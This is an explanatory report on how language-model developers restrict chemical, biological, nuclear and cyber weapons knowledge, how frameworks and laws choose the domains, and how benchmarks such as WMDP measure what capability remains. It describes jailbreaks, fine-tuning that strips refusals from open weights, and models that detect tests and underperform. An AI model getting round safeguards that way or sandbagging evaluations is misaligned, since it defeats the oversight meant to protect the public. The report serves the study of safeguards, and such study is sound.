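# Restricting weapons knowledge in language models: which domains are targeted and how remaining capability is measured

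## What it means to restrict weapons knowledge in a language model

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of documents to produce text. The documents come from across the internet and include microbiology papers, chemistry textbooks and write-ups of software flaws. Some of this material could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers and governments therefore try to limit the help that models give in hazardous domains, mainly serious cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

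According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A safeguard is any measure that limits hazardous help, whether it is applied to the training data, the model or the system around it. Safeguards are hard to target because much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate work and weapons development. For example, a public-health planner and an attacker could both ask about the weak points in a country's response to biological threats.

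### How a model acquires knowledge

A language model acquires knowledge mainly during pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training. The training software gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the model's weights to make the right word a little more likely. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and a large model has billions of them. Developers repeat this process over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months.

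Training encodes facts in a model's weights gradually. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into a model's training text and tracked the probability that the model assigned to them. Each encounter raised the probability slightly, and part of the gain faded before the next. The gain was largest for the exact wording, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for statements that required combining facts.

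This process leaves no separate record that a developer could find and delete. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried four methods of locating particular knowledge inside small public models. Editing the places that each method identified did not clearly work better than editing untargeted or random places.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that a base model may respond to a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in the training data. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well (supervised fine-tuning). They then have people rate its answers, and they reward the kinds that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Post-training can add skills,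 and much recent progress in reasoning comes from it. It also teaches the model to refuse requests, but this leaves the pretrained knowledge in place.

### Four places to put a safeguard

Developers can restrict weapons knowledge before training begins by removing documents on a hazardous topic from the pretraining data, a method called pretraining data filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, then trained new models from scratch on the rest. The research group EleutherAI argues in *Deep Ignorance* that a model without dangerous knowledge is unlikely to be much use to an attacker even if it never refuses. But filtering experiments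 are expensive and slow, the filter has to work across many languages, and whether a document counts as harmful often depends on context.

In unlearning, developers train an existing model further to sharply reduce its performance on a chosen topic, and they include other material in the training to preserve its other abilities. They can do this after a test reveals a danger, without repeating pretraining.

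Researchers describe the effect of these restrictions differently. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety presented its 2024 method as removing hazardous knowledge from the model altogether. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, refers instead to suppressing capabilities and lists robustness as a persistent problem. The second description fits the later evidence better, since the knowledge can often be recovered.

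Developers can train a model to refuse hazardous requests, which changes its responses but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Users look for wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusal. Developers then train the model on the jailbreaks they find, which is called adversarial training, and attackers look for new ones. The Singapore Consensus cites one competition that produced over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems in commercial use, though it adds that developers have greatly increased the effort an attack requires.

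Classifiers around the model check the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block or redirect what they flag. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system sent some cyber, biology and chemistry requests to an older, less capable model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

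A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the successors it released in September, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model.

Developers of leading language models usually filter at the time of use. Epoch AI, a research organisation, surveyed AI models with biological uses and found documented safeguards on 95% of the frontier language models in its sample. Those models relied heavily on such filtering. Only 1.4% of the other biological models had any documented safeguard.

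### What survives when the weights are public

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer can monitor traffic, suspend accounts and fix a fault for everyone at once. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. Some developers offer an intermediate level of access by letting customers fine-tune a closed model through an interface. Publishing weights is irreversible in practice, because a hosting site can remove its own copy but not the copies on other people's machines.

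A developer can release a classifier with a model's weights, but anyone who runs the model can trivially disable it, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The classifier still protects against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

Refusals trained into a model remain when its weights are copied, but they are easy to remove. The institute reports that dozens of training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current fine-tuned defences. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reports that even further training for a harmless purpose can weaken them.

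Unlearning also changes the model's weights, and some versions are designed to resist tampering. According to the Singapore Consensus, the best of these withstood only several hundred steps of retraining when outside teams attacked them. Data filtering has lasted longest so far. In the paper version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) found it more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best methods applied after pretraining, though a filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

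No measure of this kind is permanent. Proud and Fram point out that an attacker with enough computing power can train a model from scratch, so a safeguard in the weights can only make the knowledge harder to recover. Closed models face a similar problem, because someone who stole the weights could also remove the safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed public case of such a theft was known as of December 2025.

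### Knowledge, capability and uplift

A model may contain a fact without being able to use it, and it may be able to use the fact without making any difference to the person asking. For example, hollandaise, a warm sauce of egg yolk and butter, splits if it is overheated because the yolks curdle. A model has the relevant knowledge if it can correctly answer a question about this, and a short quiz is enough to check.

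Capability means whether and how well a model can carry out a task under given conditions. For the sauce, the model would have to write a recipe that works with the cook's own pan and stove. If the cook reports that the sauce has gone grainy, the model would also have to identify the cause and suggest a fix that works. A model could pass the quiz but fail at these tasks. Some of the work requires tacit knowledge, the practical sense that people usually get only by doing something, such as knowing how the sauce looks just before it is ready.

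Uplift is the increase in a person's success at a task when they have a model's help, compared with using only other resources. Suppose 40 people who have never made hollandaise each try it once, 20 with a model and the internet and 20 with the internet alone. If 14 people in the first group and 11 in the second succeed, the success rates are 70% and 55%, and the uplift is 15 percentage points. A highly capable model might provide almost no uplift if cooking videos already teach the task well, while a weaker model might provide a lot to beginners who cannot tell which of ten recipes to trust.

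The same distinctions apply to claims about weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. This result is good evidence that the model has knowledge, some of it tacit, and one component of capability. It does not show how much further a novice in a laboratory would get with o3 than with a search engine. Marginal risk involves a similar comparison, since it is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

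### Residual capability depends on who is asking

Residual capability is what a model can still do in a hazardous domain after a developer has applied a safeguard, with or without an effort to undo it. The effort matters so much that a single figure is rarely meaningful. Proud and Fram handle this by setting two limits. The loss of wanted skills must stay below one threshold, and the model's worst-case score on the unwanted skill must stay below another. Put simply, for someone with a budget B:

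*residual capability at B = the highest score across all question formats and all efforts that cost no more than B*

A bigger budget can only raise this number or leave it where it was.

An ordinary user types a question and accepts the reply, so B is close to zero. Refusals and classifiers provide most of the protection against this user, and a well-guarded model may give almost no hazardous help even if its weights contain a great deal of hazardous knowledge.

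A determined user can rephrase a request, break it into smaller steps and try again. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said in a November update that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure appears beside results on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, so it is only a rough guide to how often a request for weapons help would succeed.

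Someone who can modify a model's weights can run it without classifiers and soon remove its refusals. The model then retains the knowledge it gained in pretraining, except what unlearning durably removed. O'Brien and colleagues add that the risk from an open-weight model depends partly on the resources and goals of outsiders, which its developer does not control. A developer's statement that a model cannot help with some weapon is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which users it covers.

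### Proxies, and three readings of a low score

Evaluators can seldom directly measure how much a language model helps with weapons development. Running or publishing such a study may breach national security law or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, and sharing the results could cause harm. Much of the relevant data is also classified.

Evaluators use proxies, which are safer questions or tasks that stand in for the hazardous ones. In laboratory studies, a proxy might be culturing low-risk bacteria. In question tests, it might be material that borders on hazardous knowledge without containing it, as in the Center for AI Safety's WMDP benchmark. Proud and Fram used proxies even less related to the hazard, testing whether models could lose their knowledge of capital cities or a programming language.

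A proxy test is informative only to the extent that success on it predicts success on the real task, and outsiders often cannot check whether it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether current biological and chemical evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

A low score on a test of weapons knowledge can have several causes. Suppose a model gets 25% on a test with four options per question, the score expected from blind guessing. The knowledge may be absent, either because it was never in the training data or because unlearning erased it. It may still be in the weights even though this kind of question doesn't elicit it. Or the model may have refused to answer, and the scoring counted each refusal as wrong. The restriction offers much protection against someone who can modify the weights only if the knowledge is absent.

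Proud and Fram saw the difference on their harmless proxies. Two models they trained to refuse geography questions refused all 159 test questions. When the correct answer appeared among a set of candidates, the same models picked it about 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the unaltered model. The candidates came from a weaker model whose own most common answer was right about as often overall as the refusing models' picks, so an attacker would have gained little in this case.

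In the unlearning runs, the most heavily affected models' accuracy fell to between 47% and 60% on one question format, but the same models chose the true answer every time on another.

Weak elicitation, when testers make too little effort to get a model's best performance, can produce the same false reassurance. Tests can also give false reassurance if a model can detect them, because the model may then perform below its actual ability, as the Singapore Consensus warns.

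Evaluators have some ways to tell these cases apart. They can count refusals separately from wrong answers, ask for the same fact in several formats, or obtain a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards disabled (a safeguards-off variant). They can also run a tampering test, modifying the model to see whether the capability returns. If it returns after very little retraining, the knowledge was probably hidden, not removed.

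They also need a retention test, which checks the general knowledge and skill that the safeguard should leave intact, because a model that has become worse at everything will also score badly on hazardous questions. All 24 unlearning set-ups that Proud and Fram tried on geography exceeded their limits on collateral damage.

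## Which domains developers and governments restrict, and why

The largest AI developers have safety frameworks that set out which kinds of help with weapons they want to limit. These documents name a few hazardous domains and usually give each one a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer expects to need stronger safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, lists nine companies with such thresholds. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have written their own lists of hazardous domains.

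All the major lists include biological and chemical weapons. They differ on cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, and none has a threshold for ordinary bombs.

### The developers' thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has two weapons thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. The higher one concerns novel weapons. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, nuclear or radiological weapons, or explosives. Its other two thresholds concern AI systems that might sabotage the organisations using them and those that automate research.

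For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the industry should do. At the lower weapons threshold, its own plan includes classifiers, vetting of users who are exempt from them, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding. Developers should make a strong argument that neither their products nor stolen weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. Before February 2026, the policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies could set the pace.

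OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

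In its first framework, a 2023 beta version, OpenAI tracked all four kinds of CBRN weapon as one category, along with persuasion. In the 2025 version, it moved nuclear and radiological risks to a group of topics that it studies without setting thresholds, and it stopped tracking persuasion.

Google DeepMind kept chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in a single category. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the CBRN threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. The framework also has thresholds for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

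### The legal definitions

The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks, and applies whether a model makes a weapon accessible to more people or more damaging. The Code sets no common threshold, so each developer defines its own levels of acceptable risk.

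California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also have a cause the statute covers, such as a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so that clause does not cover a criminal who directs a model through a break-in.

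New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had a similar structure, with a minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in 2027.

These laws have led Anthropic and OpenAI to publish longer lists alongside the shorter ones that reflect their own priorities. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic published a separate framework that covers cyber offence and all four types of CBRN weapon, although its own policy has thresholds for only two of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, also covers all four and brings back harmful manipulation.

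| Document | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons | No threshold | No threshold |
| OpenAI's preparedness framework | High and Critical thresholds | Studied, no threshold | High and Critical thresholds |
| Google DeepMind's framework | One threshold for all CBRN | Same threshold | Own threshold |
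| EU Code of Practice | Mandatory assessment | Mandatory assessment | Mandatory assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help with a weapon | Expert-level help with a weapon | Only attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Creation or use of a weapon | Creation or use of a weapon | Only serious crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention |

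### Why biology comes first

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means the same people could not cause the same harm with older tools.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives similar criteria. The company looks for threats with high expected damage, the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. AI must clearly add to the danger that other technologies already pose, and the scenario should fit the historical record. Anthropic gives more weight to prevention where an attack would come with little warning and be hard to respond to.

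Expected damage explains much of why biology leads. Anthropic cites estimates that COVID-19 cost well over $10 trillion. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in 10,000, it would add $1 billion a year in expected damage. To add as much through bombings that each did $100 million in damage, it would have to cause ten extra bombings every year. Unlike the other weapons on these lists, a pathogen that spreads keeps causing harm long after the attack.

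Biology also ranks high on the other criteria. Anthropic argues that lack of knowledge and skill is among the main barriers to a biological attack, and a model can supply some of both. Defences are hard to build, and there may be no early warning. The same report ranks chemical weapons lower because a chemical attack would probably have to be repeated many times to reach a catastrophic scale, giving the authorities chances to intervene.

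Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or limited in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. This criterion counts against putting biology first, since Anthropic acknowledges that chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have been rare and have caused few casualties. The case for doing so therefore depends on why these attacks have been rare. A knowledgeable model could matter a great deal if would-be attackers mostly lacked expertise, but less if they mostly lacked the motive or failed at practical laboratory work that text cannot teach. Anthropic acknowledges that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters.

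Restricting biology also hinders legitimate work, because most people who ask about pathogens are students, doctors and researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. The company still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Some professionals have permission to bypass the classifiers, and according to the February report, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 such exemptions.

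Safeguards have not always fully covered high-priority domains. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in the biological classifiers on contractors' conversations and downgraded its February verdict, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

### Compared with what?

A threshold based on uplift needs a baseline for comparison. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. SB 53 excludes information that anyone can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a large general-purpose model).

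These baselines all prevent a developer from using other recent models as the comparison. Suppose five releases in a row each raise novices' success at some task by four percentage points. The fifth adds only four points over its predecessor, which may look tolerable, but 20 over the tools that existed before the first release. If the baseline moved with each release, the industry could greatly increase novices' success without any single model crossing a threshold.

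Anthropic may still justify going ahead partly by arguing that rival models already pose much of the same risk. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must approve the risk report, and Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors.

### Nuclear weapons and the problem of secrecy

Nuclear weapons easily meet any test of severity. Anthropic nevertheless narrowed the focus of its risk reports from CBRN to chemical and biological weapons, because it considers access to materials the main obstacle to nuclear and radiological ones. A group that fully understood how a nuclear bomb works would still need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Few facilities can make these materials, and governments guard them closely.

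This reasoning is persuasive when applied to terrorists but weaker when applied to states, because a government that already has nuclear material, or the industry to make it, may be short of expertise instead. In March 2025 Anthropic added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Its current thresholds concern individuals, small groups and well-resourced teams, and cover only chemical and biological weapons.

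Secrecy makes nuclear knowledge unusually difficult to test. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified as soon as anyone produces it. While a biologist at an AI company can write a virology question and mark the answer, a physicist without a security clearance often cannot know whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is right. Someone with a clearance cannot publish the marking scheme.

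Developers therefore depend on the governments that hold the secrets. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency tested Claude models and gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level its engineers could use. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025 it reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

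A private company can screen for nuclear weapons knowledge that it is not allowed to hold if a government nuclear agency tells it which warning signs to look for. But outsiders cannot check whether those signs are the right ones, and a developer in a country without nuclear weapons has no such agency at home.

### Why cyber is contested

Finding a software flaw takes the same work whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Defenders also write working attacks, because a demonstration is often the only way to prove that a flaw is serious. A model that refuses to help with this work therefore refuses people who protect hospitals and banks as well as attackers.

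Anthropic and OpenAI have handled cybersecurity differently in their frameworks. OpenAI tracks it alongside biology. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was preparing. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI added that such models can strengthen defences as well as speed up attacks.

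Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold. The company's February report gave cyberdefence as an example of a protection that people can build, in contrast to defences against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic still restricts cyber help. Its usage policy prohibits cyberattacks, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for the less restricted version of its latest model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed that the law require developers to test for offensive cyber operations, as well as biological weapons and loss of control.

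The argument that cyber is easier to defend holds only if defenders get the capability early and can act on it quickly. A browser company can send a fix to most of its users within days, but the owner of a power station or an old medical scanner may take years to repair a flaw that a model finds. Restricting access by user, as Anthropic does, gives selected defenders a head start until a comparable model is available without restrictions. It does little for organizations that aren't selected, such as a small charity or a town council.

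The difficulty also appears in how the models behave. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 without its extra production safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. For the release, the company set its cyber classifiers to leave a wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms, so they also flagged some harmless requests.

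### Known weapons and novel ones

The knowledge needed for a known weapon already exists, and the concern is that a model will help people use it who otherwise could not. A novel weapon requires solving problems nobody has solved before. A novice is unlikely to manage that even with a good assistant, so the concern there is about people who are skilled and well funded.

Anthropic's higher threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and members with recent doctorates from leading universities. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist from design to use, for a weapon whose effects could equal or exceed those of COVID-19. In February, Anthropic had described the threat as damage far beyond COVID-19's. It revised the threshold in May to require less damage but be more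 specific about what the model must be able to do.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it could use connected tools and equipment to complete the whole process of creating a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

Anthropic calls its lower threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2 in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 and called the decision about CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These statements are compatible only because CB-2 requires a model to replace a scarce specialist, which is more than giving significant help.

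In September, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. Anthropic still released it with the expanded biological safeguards already on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic plans a similar expansion, to cover more kinds of use, once a model reaches CB-2. Staying below the threshold therefore made less practical difference than the label suggests.

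Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, also stayed below CB-2, although its results were stronger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card on an exercise in which teams worked on stand-in problems, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited only loosely relevant literature and overestimated how new its minor variations were.

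The AI commentator Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but objected that Anthropic had not said what higher score would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden improvement before it happened. MCNAIR had raised a related concern in its review of the decision on Mythos 5.1. Most of the case for staying below CB-2 rested on the model's failures of judgement and originality in labour-intensive exercises with human testers. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for this threshold since May.

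In 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests chosen in advance, because such tests can miss new dangers or turn out stricter than the danger warrants, and because its best tests keep changing. METR notes that xAI and Magic, by contrast, rely heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can easily check a fixed score, but its value depends on the quality of the test. Without a fixed score, they have to trust the developer's judgement when a release depends on it.

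Anthropic also handled doubt differently at the two thresholds. In one trial for the lower threshold, it set the line at 2.8 times the score of people working without Claude. Claude Opus 4 reached only 2.53 times in 2025, but Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. It was again unsure about Mythos 5, but decided that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. The difference in treatment is smaller for the public versions, which have expanded safeguards. Those safeguards do not cover customers who receive a less restricted version, so preventing misuse by these customers depends largely on how well Anthropic vets them.

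### What the lists leave out

None of the three developers' frameworks has a threshold for bombs or guns, although these have killed far more people in terrorist attacks than chemical and biological weapons have. The usual reasons, which follow from the criteria above, are that a single bomb seldom kills thousands, that police have long experience watching for purchases of the ingredients, and that instructions have been available for decades, so a model adds less to what a determined person could already find.

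Leaving explosives out is a choice, since the US federal statute on weapons of mass destruction covers ordinary bombs as well as chemical, biological and radiological weapons. SB 53 does not cover ordinary bombs. The 1995 Oklahoma City truck bomb killed 168 people, more than three times the number in the Californian definition. If someone built such a bomb today with a model's expert advice, SB 53's clause on weapons assistance would not apply.

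Models may still refuse to help with a weapon that the thresholds leave out. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits help with high-yield explosives, and developers train models to refuse many kinds of request that no threshold covers. But a domain with a threshold also gets dedicated tests, published judgements and usually its own classifiers. General safety testing covers other harms together, so each gets only part of the testers' attention. The system card for Opus 5.5, for example, records a slight fall in the model's rate of harmless responses, mainly on requests about illegal substances, and no threshold decision depended on it.

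The lists may reflect what developers find easy to imagine or test, and the frameworks offer some support for this. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is measurable, and it describes its tracked categories as areas with mature evaluations. Nuclear knowledge, which is hard for a company to test, has no threshold at OpenAI or Anthropic. Biology has expert consultants, question sets and a recent pandemic. A danger without experts, question sets or a recent example would have trouble getting onto a list, however serious it was.

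Developers can reply that a threshold would not restrain anyone if nobody could measure whether a model had crossed it. Anthropic also argues that working closely on a few threats produces stronger safeguards than covering many thinly, and that some of those safeguards carry over to other domains. For instance, a classifier system built for biology can be retrained for chemistry. The EU Code offers another remedy by requiring its signatories to look for serious risks beyond the four it names.

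These replies justify a short list of priorities, but they don't show that the domains left off it are safe. How easily a domain can be measured is a poor guide to whether it is safe. For example, in its threshold for automated research, Anthropic names weapons development as a field in which very fast progress could threaten international security. For now it evaluates only the automation of AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

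## Question tests of hazardous knowledge

The quickest way to check what a language model knows about a hazardous domain is to give it a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and count the correct answers. This requires no laboratory work or cyberattacks, and another team can repeat the test on a different model the same day. Many researchers who study safeguards use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which the Center for AI Safety and its partners released in March 2024.

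### Building the WMDP benchmark

WMDP has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to produce. Academics and technical consultants described the stages an attacker would go through, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know to get through them. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

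The writers asked about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous knowledge, borders on it or forms one part of it. They could not ask for the most dangerous facts directly, because publishing those facts would help attackers. Similarly, a restaurant could test a cook without revealing its secret hollandaise recipe by asking how egg yolk keeps melted butter from separating, or how to make béarnaise, a closely related sauce. A cook who answered well could probably get close to the recipe, though the restaurant would not know for certain.

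Some topics have far more questions than others. In cybersecurity, about 1,240 of the 1,987 questions concern finding flaws and preparing attacks, a stage the Center describes as often the hardest. Only 20 concern reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target. In chemistry, 127 of the 408 questions fall under general knowledge. Many of the cybersecurity questions ask what a piece of code does, so a model that reads code well has an advantage even with little knowledge of hacking.

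The team left out any question that domain experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two further experts judged each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers helped the team assess the whole set against US export controls.

The team used 122 of the rejected biology questions to test whether the public questions are a good proxy for more hazardous ones. If they are, a model should score about equally well on both sets. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, did so both before and after the team applied its unlearning method, RMU. This is encouraging, but the check covered only one model and one subject. The same process also produced both sets of questions. If the writers tended to give answers away through their wording, they probably did so in both sets, and the scores would match partly for that reason.

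### A gauge and a target

Evaluators use WMDP for two purposes, one of which is to gauge how much hazardous knowledge a model has. The Center thinks a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

Researchers also use WMDP to test methods for removing knowledge, trying to lower a model's WMDP score while keeping its scores on general tests up. The Center supplies documents for the model to forget. For biology, these are research papers, including the ones used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, they are passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Researchers train the model to forget the documents and then test it on the questions, which they keep out of the training. A developer would need to remove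 a whole area of knowledge, so a method that only suppressed the answers to the 3,668 questions would be of little use.

The Center tried to remove only biology and cyber knowledge because it was unsure whether the benefit of removing chemistry knowledge would justify the damage to a model's general abilities.

Using WMDP as a target makes it a less reliable measure of knowledge, because a method can lower the score without removing any. The system in *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) is an extreme example. It sorts the unwanted material into topics, has a language model write a refusal rule for each, and applies the rules when a question arrives. It refused more than 93% of the questions in each part of WMDP and less than 4% of those in MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. These are good results for a filter, but they measure only how often the system refused, and filtering leaves the underlying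 model's knowledge unchanged. The Center's reading of a low score is therefore reliable only if nobody has altered or filtered the model to produce that score.

### Reading a score against chance

Because blind guessing earns about 25%, that score on WMDP is roughly equivalent to zero. A simple correction assumes that the model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest:

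*score = k + (1 − k) / 4, which gives k = (score − 25%) / 75%*

A model that scores 40% would therefore know about 20% of the answers.

In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) added a component to Zephyr-7B that compares each question with the material to be forgotten. If the two are similar enough, the component shifts the model's internal activity away from that topic while the model generates its answer. Accuracy on the WMDP cyber questions fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%.

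The model's correct answers fell from about 856 to about 526, when guessing would give 497 on average. A guessing model would score between 23.1% and 26.9% in 19 attempts out of 20, so its score of 26.47% is indistinguishable from guessing. By the formula, the share of cyber answers that the model knew fell from 24% to 2%. On MMLU, which also has four options per question, the share fell from 45% to 44%.

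The score of 26.47% describes what a user gets while the component is running. The model still has all its cyber knowledge, because the method never changes its weights. Turani and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the method for closed models, since anyone with the weights could remove the component and recover the original model.

The 0.85-point drop on MMLU could reflect the loss of an entire subject, such as computer security. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a model that fell from 60% to 25% in one of them would lose only 0.6 points overall.

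Differences of a point between papers mean little. When the Center tested the same model without any safeguard, the model scored 44.0% on the cyber questions and 58.1% on MMLU, each about a point from Turani and colleagues' starting figures.

The table's ranges cover the scores of 95% of blind guessers. They are wider for the parts with fewer questions, where luck affects the score more. The model scores are from the Center and date from 2024.

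| Part of WMDP | Questions | Range for blind guessing | Zephyr-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 22.6% to 27.4% | 63.7% | 82.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 23.1% to 26.9% | 44.0% | 55.3% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 20.8% to 29.2% | 45.8% | 64.7% |

GPT-4 already answered more than four-fifths of the biology questions correctly in 2024, which left little room to tell stronger models apart.

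### Right answers without the knowledge

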